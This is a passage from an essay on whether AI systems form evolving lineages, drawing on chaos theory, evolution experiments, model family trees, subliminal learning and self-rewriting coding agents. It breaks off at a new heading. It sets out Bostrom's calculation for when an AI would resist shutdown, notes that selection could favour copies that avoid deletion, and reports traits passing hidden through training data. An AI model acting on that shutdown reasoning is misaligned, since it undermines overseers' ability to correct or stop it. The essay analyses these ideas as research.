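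Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His position therefore combines two of the four views. In his view, an AI system's final goals may be as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but its intermediate goals are familiar.

The argument assumes that the system has a goal that depends on its own survival. Let *p* be its chance of success if it keeps running and *q* the chance that the goal comes about anyway if someone switches it off. If success is worth *V* to the system and resisting shutdown would cost *c* in the same units, then resistance that was sure to work would pay only if

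(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

Suppose a system's chance of achieving its goal is *p* if it resists being stopped and *q* if it doesn't. Let *p* be 0.9, and let resisting have a downside equal to a fifth of the value of success. If nobody else will do the job, *q* is 0 and resisting is worthwhile. If a good replacement is ready to take over, *q* might be 0.85, and resisting is not worthwhile. If the system's goal is to do what its operators want, it has a reason to stop when they order it to.

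The view also assumes something about which goals are common. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others open. If a system is equally likely to prefer any of the four, it has a three in four chance of having a reason to stay on. But this argument only counts possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. They can favour systems that accept shutdown, although they can select only on the behaviour they see, and most useful jobs require the system to be running.

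Finally, the system must take itself into account when it plans, which ordinary chess programs can't do. Agents that work on computers for days fit this assumption better, because they may have to keep track of servers, passwords and their own running programs to finish the job.

Natural selection can produce self-protective behaviour without any planning, as when bacteria swim away from poison. An AI lineage might therefore protect itself because doing so serves its goals or because selection favoured the habit. Changing a system's goals might be enough if they are why it resists shutdown, but a habit produced by selection could return for as long as systems that had it left more copies.

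### One kind of life

The main objection to the fourth view is that its animal examples all come from one kind of life. Birds, apes and octopuses are made of cells, have one body each, depend on scarce energy and die. They also inherited a good deal from common ancestors. The traits that recur among them may be ones that suit such animals, and AI systems are very different from animals.

Kershenbaum told Quanta Magazine that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was "a little slime ball", and that almost every animal alive descends from it, including many that aren't clever. Ancestry alone therefore can't explain why a few lineages became intelligent. This is a good reply to the claim that octopuses and people inherited their intelligence. It is less convincing against the claim that they inherited similar components, since the same solutions may evolve easily in any lineage with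 neurons. Laboratory replays of evolution that use living cells can't remove this doubt either.

Comparing brains with AI offers some evidence for this view. According to *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), neural networks that perform better represent information more like brains do. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that this likeness can't be an accident of one training procedure, because brains and networks learn in very different ways. That seems right, but the likeness could still come from the similar pictures and sentences that both learn from.

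In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) place natural and artificial systems on maps of possible forms of cognition and find clusters with large gaps between them. They attribute the gaps to evolutionary history, physical limits and the limits of current design. Gaps caused by physical limits should remain empty whatever happens in AI, but AI could fill those left by evolutionary history because it doesn't share that history.

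The same reasoning works for single traits. To judge whether a trait will carry over to AI, name its cause in animals and ask whether AI systems face that cause. Aeroplanes have wings because they need lift, as birds do. They don't have feathers, which birds inherited from dinosaurs. Some traits of minds might compare like this:

| Trait in animals | Probable cause | Do AI systems face it? |
|---|---|---|
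| Grouping scenes into objects | Whole scenes almost never recur | Yes, if they must act in new situations |
| Memory for particular events | Food and danger vary with time and place | Similar problems arise in long tasks |
| Economical wiring | Space and energy are scarce | Partly, since operators can buy more of both |
| Predicting what others will do | Success depends on rivals and partners | Yes, if they deal with people or other agents |
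| Avoiding death | Dead animals leave no more offspring | Less so, if other copies survive |
| Caring for relatives | Relatives carry the same genes | Perhaps towards their own copies |

If AI systems face the same problem as animals, they are likely to evolve some solution, but it may not work as it does in animals. They may also have a way around the problem that animals lack. When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost unless others have learned it too, so animals have almost no alternative to avoiding death. An AI system with a thousand identical copies loses almost nothing when one of them stops. But if people tried to delete every copy, selection would favour any that could avoid deletion.

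The test depends on knowing what causes intelligence to evolve, and biologists still disagree about that. Many have explained large brains in primates by the demands of living in groups. But octopuses live mostly alone, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* concludes that such demands don't account for their brains. If intelligence has more than one cause, an AI lineage might come to share many of apes' abilities without ever facing the social pressures that shaped apes.

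## How repeatable evolution is, and what chaos leaves predictable

The four views first disagree about how repeatable evolution is. Yudkowsky and Soares think a second run of evolution would almost certainly not produce humans. People who expect AI to share general features with natural minds rely on some results appearing in almost every run. Repeatability matters less to Boudry and Friederich's view, because a breeder can discard any result.

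Evolving AI populations could be both unpredictable in detail and predictably different from human minds if evolution is like the weather, which is hard to forecast far ahead but has a predictable climate. A one-line formula can show how averages stay predictable even when the exact path doesn't.

### A population that keeps crashing

Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and keep applying the rule

*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*).

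Biologists use rules like this for animals that breed fast but starve when they get crowded. *x* is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and the rule gives next year's. If the population starts at 0.3, it goes to 0.84, then 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09. The rule has no random element, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 will get the same numbers.

If a second population starts 10<sup>−10</sup> higher than the first, the gap between them roughly doubles each year. After 33 doublings, the gap is 8.6 billion times its original size, nearly as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1, and the first population no longer helps predict the second. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 years.

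The averages are much more predictable. A typical population spends about 20.5 per cent of its years below 0.1, whatever its starting size. An insurer could price a policy against crashes without knowing which years would be bad.

To see why, write *x* as the squared sine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Each step of the rule doubles the angle and, if the result is above 90, subtracts it from 180, so 120 becomes 60. The doubling also stretches small differences, so nobody can predict the path for long. Angles that start evenly spread stay that way, because each step stretches each half of the range over the whole of it. *x* is below 0.1 when the angle is below 18.4 degrees, which is true of 20.5 per cent of evenly spread angles.

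A few starting points are exceptions. A population at exactly 0.75 stays there for ever, though the slightest disturbance sends it off.

### Chaos, chance and ignorance

A forecast can fail because of ignorance, chance or chaos. Someone who didn't know the crowding rule would fail out of ignorance, and could correct that by studying the records. If a coin toss decided each year whether the population doubled or halved, the outcome would be due to chance, and even complete knowledge of the present wouldn't let anyone predict next year. Under chaos, next year is easy to forecast, but forecasting the fiftieth year is hopeless.

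In principle, people could tell chance from chaos by rerunning a process from exactly the same state, since a purely chaotic process would repeat itself. Nobody can do this with living things, but it is often easy with software, because programs usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. Anyone who kept the seed could replay every mutation in the evolution of a population of programs, though this wouldn't help them forecast a run that nobody had done yet.

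### When evolution itself is chaotic

The best design for an organism often depends on what the rest of the population is doing. A taste for a particular food, for example, is most useful when few others share it. This is called frequency-dependent selection. Biologists often picture selection as improving a population until it reaches the best available design and stops, but that picture may not hold when selection is frequency-dependent. *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution* (Ispolatov and Doebeli, 2013) shows that this kind of selection can make evolution chaotic even when chance plays no part.

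Their model follows the average values of *d* traits in a single species whose members compete with one another. Trait *i* changes at the rate

d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = Σ *b<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* + Σ *a<sub>ijk</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>k</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*³.

The two sums describe how competition pushes on the trait, depending on all the animal's traits, and the last term stops any trait from becoming too extreme. Ispolatov and Doebeli drew the coefficients *a* and *b* at random, 50 sets for each number of traits, and tested for chaos by measuring whether paths from nearby starting points drifted apart. A handful of traits usually evolved to fixed values. Chaos became noticeable at about 15 traits and predominant at about 35, and above 75 almost every case was chaotic. When they removed the terms through which one trait affects another, the traits always evolved to fixed values.

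More traits lead to more chaos because a resting point is stable only if the population returns to it from every direction. In a rough calculation, the two estimate that any one direction is stable with a probability of about 0.85. All directions are then stable about 44 per cent of the time with five traits, but only about five times in a million with 75. Systems with more traits also have more resting points, though in this calculation not nearly enough to offset the lower chance that each one is stable.

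As with the crashing population, the averages remain predictable. Once there are enough traits, the share of time a trait spends at each level follows the same three-peaked curve whatever the coefficients are, after an adjustment for the number of traits. Individual traits can also stay predictable for a while after the population as a whole has become unpredictable. In one run with 150 traits, two populations that started almost identical stayed close in two of the traits for a long time, although they were already separating in others.

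In real populations, chaos amplifies small differences that arise by chance. For example, the exact timing of a mutation may slightly shift a population's traits, and Ispolatov and Doebeli think this could lead to a vastly different species in the distant future.

They also argue that any realistic model with many traits is probably chaotic, because nearly all their random ones are. This counting argument has the same weakness as those about the space of minds, since real species aren't random draws from a list of equations. They also admit that biologists have little data on how many traits affect competition.

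*Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2015), a later paper from the same school, points out that smooth equations like these describe the limit of a very large population whose members are born and die by chance. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017), also from that school, lets one species split into many. When species have only a few traits, their evolution is simple if there are few species, often complicated at intermediate numbers, and simple again once species have filled the space of possible traits. If AI followed the same pattern, a half-filled market would be harder to forecast than a new or crowded one.

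### Learning that never settles

Learners who adapt to one another can produce chaos in much simpler settings. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors from experience. They found chaos in the zero-sum version, in which one player wins whatever the other loses, though the path could be simple or complex depending on where the players began. In their abstract, as quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), they call this the first demonstration of chaotic learning in a basic two-person game.

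Perfectly rational players would choose each move a third of the time. The learners don't settle on that mix, but under the usual mathematical model of such learning, they play each move a third of the time on average over the long run. A player shifts from paper toward rock only while rock is earning more. If the player never comes close to abandoning either move, the shifts between them must cancel out over time, which means the two moves earn the same on average. All three moves can earn the same only if the opponent has, on average, played them equally often.

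In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer generated two-player games at random and found that learning converged in some but cycled or became chaotic in others. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended this to games with many players and many possible moves, and found that the range of conditions under which learning converges shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

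*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos can occur even when two players have only two moves each, although it takes a much more orderly form. The paper also notes that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on, which is a problem for all this work. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) finds that mistakes can lead to chaos but can also suppress it and bring the players to the rational outcome.

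AI agents that adapt to one another, such as spam writers and spam filters, seem closer to these games than to a population adapting to a fixed environment. Nobody could predict which trick spammers will be using in three years, though it would be much safer to predict that no single trick will dominate for long.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

These models show that evolution could be chaotic, but not that it is. Biologists have tried something like Gould's replay of the tape of life on a small scale. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results, including those of the longest such experiment. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day researchers move 1 per cent of every culture into fresh broth, where the bacteria grow back in six or seven generations. Every 500 generations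 they freeze a sample, which they can later revive. The populations have passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* (2020).

All twelve populations became fitter, grew faster and evolved larger cells. Many of the useful mutations fell in the same genes, though rarely at the same letter of DNA. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Most also reached very similar fitness in the broth they evolved in, but they differ considerably when fed something else. If developers select several lines of AI systems on one test, those lines might likewise get similar scores on it but behave quite differently elsewhere.

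The big exception is one population that began to live on citrate after more than 31,000 generations. The broth contains citrate to bind iron, but *E. coli* normally can't live on it when oxygen is present. The population's numbers then rose several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had gained this ability when Blount and colleagues wrote.

A single extremely rare mutation could explain this, in which case it might have occurred in any population at any time. Or earlier mutations might have prepared the way. To find out, Blount and others restarted the population from 16 points in its frozen history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays that began at generation 20,000 or later, so at least some preparatory mutations must have occurred by then.

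Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the benefit of using citrate fell and then recovered, rather than building up steadily. Citrate use would have been slightly helpful to the original ancestor. But early mutations for living on glucose were so valuable that any rare citrate user lost out to cells that had them, and these mutations also changed the cell in ways that made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly helpful again. By then, adaptation to glucose had slowed, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

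This unpredictability looks like chance combined with a good deal of ignorance that later research reduced, and it isn't evidence of chaos. It is also hard to tell how lucky the citrate users were, because one success in twelve populations is compatible with a probability of anything from about 0.2 to 38 per cent for each population.

In another of the twelve populations, one lineage eventually drove out a rival that had been fitter. Researchers replayed the contest from frozen samples and found that the winning lineage succeeded because it was more likely to produce very useful mutations. Someone judging by fitness alone would have predicted the wrong winner, but would have had a good chance of predicting the right one if they had known how readily each lineage could improve.

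Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such experiments on 17 species, from viruses to multicellular organisms. Repeated populations usually evolve in broadly the same direction. Fitness is the most repeatable, followed by particular traits and then genes. There are exceptions, such as five populations of algae that responded to extra carbon dioxide in two completely different ways. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, a study of starving bacteria, reports both extreme parallelism and frequent dependence on earlier mutations. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes a survey of evolution in nature, in which separate groups of animals, plants and yeasts often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes.

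History matters more the longer two lineages have been apart. After Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria had evolved on glucose for 2,000 generations, researchers moved bacteria from each one to maltose. The populations differed greatly in fitness at first but became much more alike within 1,000 generations. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, whose lineages split far earlier, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers evolved a beak for the job and the aye-aye a specialised finger, because neither lineage had the body part the other used.

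So if AI systems evolve under the same selection, the descendants of one model should adapt in more similar ways than the descendants of unrelated models. This is some evidence against the more ambitious hopes for convergence, because the gap between a neural network and an animal is far wider than any in these experiments. It is weaker evidence against the prediction that both will become good at whatever the environment rewards.

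### Fifty populations of programs

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, replayed evolution in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but do nothing else useful. Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logic functions, from twice as fast for the simplest to 32 times as fast for the most complex. The most complex, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every place where they match.

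The EQU function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Sixteen mutations would have been enough in principle, but the lineages that evolved it took between 51 and 721 mutational steps. The first programs to perform EQU relied on 17 to 43 instructions to do so. No single simpler function was an essential step, because each was missing from the parent of at least one of these programs. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation.

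Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions they rewarded. When they removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, although these populations produced more different programs. The researchers argue that rewarding convenient intermediate steps did not rig the experiment, because evolutionary theory requires such steps.

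The rewards therefore predicted the outcome much better than the details of any lineage did. The odds that a single population in the standard environment would evolve EQU were still close to even, but if ten such populations evolved separately, the chance that at least one would evolve it would be about 99.8 per cent. It is much safer to forecast that some lineage will acquire an ability than that a particular one will, and with software one success may be enough, because others can copy it.

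This was one system with one graded set of rewards. Taylor and Hallam (1998), in *Replaying the Tape*, ran a different system of self-copying programs many times and found the same general behaviour in every run but significantly different outcomes. They advised researchers to do at least nine runs before trusting a result, but anyone who watches AI evolve in the world at large will have only one run to observe.

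### What would come back if the tape ran twice

Lenski's bacteria and the Avida programs could already reproduce when the experiments began. In the 1990s Walter Fontana and Leo Buss tried to find out what would reappear if evolution restarted from before anything could reproduce. They invented an artificial chemistry, AlChemy, whose molecules are small programs in the lambda calculus, a notation in which any program can take any other as its input. The computer picks two programs at random, feeds one to the other, adds the result to the collection and deletes a random program to keep the total constant. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times or more, with no goal set for the programs.

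Fontana and Buss (1994), in *What would be conserved if "the tape were played twice"?*, named three features that they expected to see again:

- programs that reproduce themselves
- if something prevents self-copying, groups of programs that keep one another in existence
- larger groups, formed when such groups combine.

Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, reran the original code on modern machines. Self-maintaining groups appeared more readily than Fontana and Buss had thought, even when copying was allowed, and some contained hundreds of different programs. A group usually survived when the researchers replaced 90 per cent of its members with the simplest copying program, though it was often barely recognisable afterwards.

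Attempts to combine groups were much less successful. The researchers put together 455 pairs of groups that had formed in separate runs. In about 68 per cent of the pairs, neither group survived in recognisable form. In 27 per cent, one displaced the other, and in about 5 per cent they coexisted. Larger groups can therefore form, but predicting that a given pair will form one would usually be wrong.

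In one experiment, Mathis and colleagues came close to separating sensitivity to small differences from sensitivity to chance. They took established groups of programs and either replaced ten programs with random ones or kept the programs and changed the random seed, which changed the order of collisions. After either change, one group returned to nearly the same membership, while another often turned into something else. A third sometimes recovered from the replacement but always drifted away when the order of collisions changed. So even within one artificial chemistry, how repeatable evolution is depends on which group has formed.

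Within a run of AlChemy, the programs kept changing, but their average length and diversity stayed within a characteristic range. That range differed from run to run, so the averages became predictable only after a particular group of programs had established itself. In the crashing population, by contrast, every typical start leads to the same 20.5 per cent, so anyone can calculate the figure in advance.

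The results also depended on how the researchers generated the initial random programs. When they used a different method, with copying banned, the soup quickly collapsed into a single program that returns its input. The features Fontana and Buss called generic therefore appear only with certain starting mixtures. AI also has an unusual starting mixture, because so much of it comes from human writing. A result that appears in every run from that mixture might not appear in runs from another.

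### Forecasting the survivors

A forecast about survivors can succeed even when the individuals behave at random. The economist Armen Alchian made this argument about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He objected to the usual assumption that firms maximise profit, arguing that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain. But firms that lose money close, whatever their owners intended, so an economist can still predict something about the firms that remain.

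Alchian imagined motorists leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Suppose there are 1,000 drivers and ten roads. Nobody can predict where a given driver will end up, but anyone who knows which road has petrol can predict that about 100 drivers, give or take 20, will still be moving next week, all of them on that road. If the petrol is moved to another road, the drivers still moving will be the ones on that road instead, even though no driver has changed direction.

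The same reasoning would work for AI systems. If electricity became much more expensive, the surviving systems would use less of it per task on average, whether their designers had planned for this, guessed or copied a rival. Such forecasts are usually about changes, because it is easier to predict which way a population will shift when a cost rises than what the population will look like.

Alchian's argument has limits. In his example of the motorists, the forecaster has to know which road has petrol, and at least one driver must have taken it. Bacteria, for example, had citrate available for 31,000 generations before any of them could use it. Survival also requires only that a firm do well enough against the competition it faces. Where competition is weak, useless traits can last a long time, so these forecasts work better where competition is strong.

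### When the rules change

The figure of 20.5 per cent holds only for the rule that produced it. Suppose the 4 in the rule falls to 3.2, perhaps because the animals have damaged their pasture and now breed more slowly. The population then settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80 and never drops below 0.1 again. Its path is now easy to forecast, but not from the old averages. An insurer who set premiums from a thousand years of earlier records would still be charging for crashes that no longer happen.

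A changing environment doesn't always do this. In Ispolatov and Doebeli's model, the species alters the conditions under which it evolves, because the value of each trait depends on the rest of the population. The long-run pattern is still stable, because one fixed equation governs how the conditions change and the list of traits never grows. If the damage to the pasture also followed a fixed rule, a forecaster could add the state of the pasture as a variable and look for averages in the larger system.

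Forecasts become unreliable when a lineage evolves an ability they didn't account for. Before citrate use evolved, someone could have measured the bacteria's growth on glucose for 30,000 generations and made good forecasts from it. The new ability then gave the population another food and let it grow several times larger, and its waste products built up in the broth. No one could have predicted from the earlier averages when that jump would happen or how large it would be.

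A population's averages can jump even when the rules it evolves under stay fixed. In *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) analyse populations whose average fitness holds steady for long periods while their genes drift at random among equally fit variants. Eventually a fitter variant appears, and average fitness jumps. A long period of steady fitness may therefore mean that a population has reached its attractor, or only that it hasn't yet found a fitter variant.

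Lineages can also change how they vary. Half of Lenski's populations evolved higher mutation rates, but this is a modest change compared with what software might do, because the bacteria still mutate in the ordinary ways. *From episodes to populations* describes a broader class of systems, such as AlChemy, in which whatever an interaction produces can go on to act on other things. An AI system that writes a better tool for designing AI systems would belong to this class. Its descendants would vary in ways that none of its ancestors could, and might never return to an earlier design. Nobody could then assume that the lineage had a fixed attractor, or that past averages would help much in predicting later ones.

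This makes the breeder scenario easier to forecast than the ecosystem scenario, whether or not it is safer. A company that uses the same tests and training methods for each generation keeps the rules fixed. If it lets its AI systems redesign the training methods, the rules become less stable, even if people still choose which systems to keep.

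## Whether today's AI systems form lineages

Biologists' findings from bacteria are relevant to AI only if AI systems have descendants that resemble them. Companies that keep their models private hide most of the evidence, but many developers share theirs on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download a model, alter it and post the result. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on the site and drew family trees for those with known parents.

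### Family trees on Hugging Face

A developer who adapts someone else's model can name the original in a tag on the new model's page, and the three researchers used these tags to link child models to their parents. Developers can make a child by fine-tuning, which trains the parent's weights further on new data; by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory; or by merging, which combines the weights of two or more parents. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. The deepest family trees have nearly 40 generations.

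To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task, treating them as a kind of DNA. Among fine-tuned models, members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each child changed one label in ten at random, it would share 90 per cent of its labels with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 81 per cent, because each would have changed independently. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same ways.

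Some of this likeness may come from the record-keeping, since siblings' tags name the same parent and the parent's tags don't. But individual traits also change in consistent directions. Licences changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive commercial licences to more open ones, even where this might break the parent's terms. Large base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list a few or only English. A child's documentation is about half as long as its parent's. In about 30 per cent of derived models, the documentation contains a phrase showing that software wrote it. The task changed in 23 per cent of pairs, and 95 per cent of those changes fit a single ordering, in which translation models, for example, come before text generators.

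Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressure from the market or developers' habits. But in the Price equation they belong to the second term, the average change from parent to child, and they would continue even if every model left the same number of descendants. Demonstrating selection would require showing that models with a given trait, such as an open licence, leave more descendants than models without it. The number of descendants varies widely, but the team compared the traits of parents with those of their children, not the traits of models that have many descendants with those of models that have none. Hugging Face therefore has variation, heredity and a strong mutation bias. It probably has selection too, but these figures don't measure it.

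Labels also don't record whether a model flatters or deceives its users. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent's weights, so it probably inherits far more than its labels record. The trees also miss some relatives, such as two sizes of the same Qwen model, because each is listed as a separate base model.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A quirk that a model shares with its source but not with other models would be stronger evidence of heredity. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such quirks can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, then train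 a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, although its training data never mentioned cats.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the original experiments showed this works as long as teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started as copies of one trained network. An invented example shows why that might matter. Suppose that in one network, any adjustment that increases its liking for owls also makes it write 087 slightly more often. Training an identical network to write 087 more often could then increase its liking for owls. In a network with different weights, 087 would probably have no connection to owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a similar explanation.

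Later work shows that a common base helps greatly but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose history they knew exactly. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 per cent of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and read their training text in a different order, 19 per cent of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between models with different architectures.

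They also tested whether the frequency of each number was enough to transmit the preference. They counted how often the teacher wrote each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in another. In earlier experiments on other models, shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect.

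Whether a trait survives more than one generation matters for evolution. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations in three lineages. They trained the first model in each lineage on text about owls, and it then mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Each generation after it was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers produced by the previous model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell to 56 per cent in the first generation and 21 per cent in the tenth. The base model without this training did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. Nothing in the experiment rewarded mentioning owls, so the trait persisted through inheritance alone.

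The team also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction that the owl training produced. In the tenth generation, the shift was still more than half as large as in the first model. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used during training, the shift was smaller but still present, even though the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. Someone who checked only the models' answers in that condition would have concluded that the trait was gone.

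These lineages may be unusually favourable cases. The researchers chose two of the three because the first models in those lineages produced plenty of usable numbers, while some models trained in the same way produced hardly any. Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the instructions used in its training, but in only 13 per cent without them, close to its starting rate of 9 per cent.

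Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The dependence on context is better established, because Vo and colleagues found it too. Inheritance by this route is also inexact, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Even so, developers increasingly train models on other models' output, and removing every visible trace of a trait from that output doesn't guarantee that the new model won't acquire it.

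### An agent that rewrites its own code

Prompts and agent code can have descendants too, and researchers have evolved both in experiments. In agent code they can record every change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a short program that let it run commands and edit files. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the agent's descendants could differ only in the program. Each round had four steps:

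1. A fixed rule picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent examined its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code to make a new agent.
3. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks.
4. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing Python software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the gains came from better tools, such as one that replaced only a few lines of a file, and others from better methods, such as attempting a task several times and picking the best result.

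Improvement slowed when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that later agents had become better at improving agents. Results were also worse without the archive, when each agent had to build on the latest version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Similarly, one Avida population reached its most complex function through a harmful mutation.

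The inherited code also worked with other language models, so a trait can persist after the model it evolved with is replaced. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the inherited code solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original code with the same model solved 19 per cent.

All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here. But people chose the tests and wrote the rules for picking parents, so Boudry sees the system as under human control. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test misses something people care about, such as safety, the loop could make the problem worse with each generation. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, so the rules of their evolution can change.

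### How much AI builds its own successors

AI does a growing share of the work on its successors in the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that its agents hand hours of work to other agents. More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. The company reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its successor without human help, and writes that "we are not there yet".

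Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much easier standard to meet than AI improving itself without human help.

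In evolutionary terms, AI supplies a growing share of the variation in these laboratories, while people still decide which variants to keep. Müller and colleagues cite reports that some AI systems have copied themselves to other computers, but copying alone doesn't make a population evolve.

### A one-way tree of designs

Standard evolutionary theory is a rather poor fit for AI that designs its successors. A mutation in DNA is usually small and can be reversed by a later one, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) works out what these differences would change.

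In 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher published a theorem on how average fitness changes between generations. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, so it can never fall. For example, if half a population leaves one copy each and half leaves three, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean is 2.5.

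Mutation removes that guarantee, and it can even make the best design lose. Fitness can be pictured as the height of a hill, and mutations as steps away from the top. In Harris's formula for organisms with two traits, a population on a hill about as wide as a typical mutation grows at 38 per cent of the rate its peak would allow, because so many offspring land on the slopes. On a hill ten times as wide, a population grows at 90 per cent of the rate its peak would allow, so it outgrows the first population even if its hill is only half as high. Experiments with viruses support this prediction. If AI designers also made random errors, selection might favour designs that tolerate alteration over designs that perform best.

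To model AI that deliberately designs its successors, Harris replaces the hills with an endlessly branching tree in which each point is a program. Each program determines which successors it is likely to propose. People decide how much computing power those successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness. No program appears twice, so the population can't settle into a fixed mixture of designs.

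A lineage's size after *t* generations is then

*Z*(*t*) = *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × … × *m<sub>t</sub>*,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mean fitness of its members in the first generation, and so on. The lineage exponent is the growth per generation in the long run, or the value that the *t*-th root of *Z*(*t*) approaches as *t* increases.

A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and 0.5 doubles every two generations, so it grows 32-fold in ten. A rival with a steady mean fitness of 1.5 grows about 58-fold. The first lineage has the higher average fitness, 2.25, but its long-run growth factor is only about 1.41 per generation, because growth multiplies and a bad generation shrinks everything gained before it. After 100 generations, the steady lineage would be about 360 times as large. A company that compared the two only in a generation when the first lineage's fitness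 was 4 would choose the one that grows more slowly in the long run.

No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. If every exponent exists, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually becomes a negligible share of the population, however well it does at first.

Engineers have already begun to select for something similar. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It guides the search by how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. A measure like this might also have identified the eventual winner in the replayed contest between two lineages of Lenski's bacteria.

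### What locking adds

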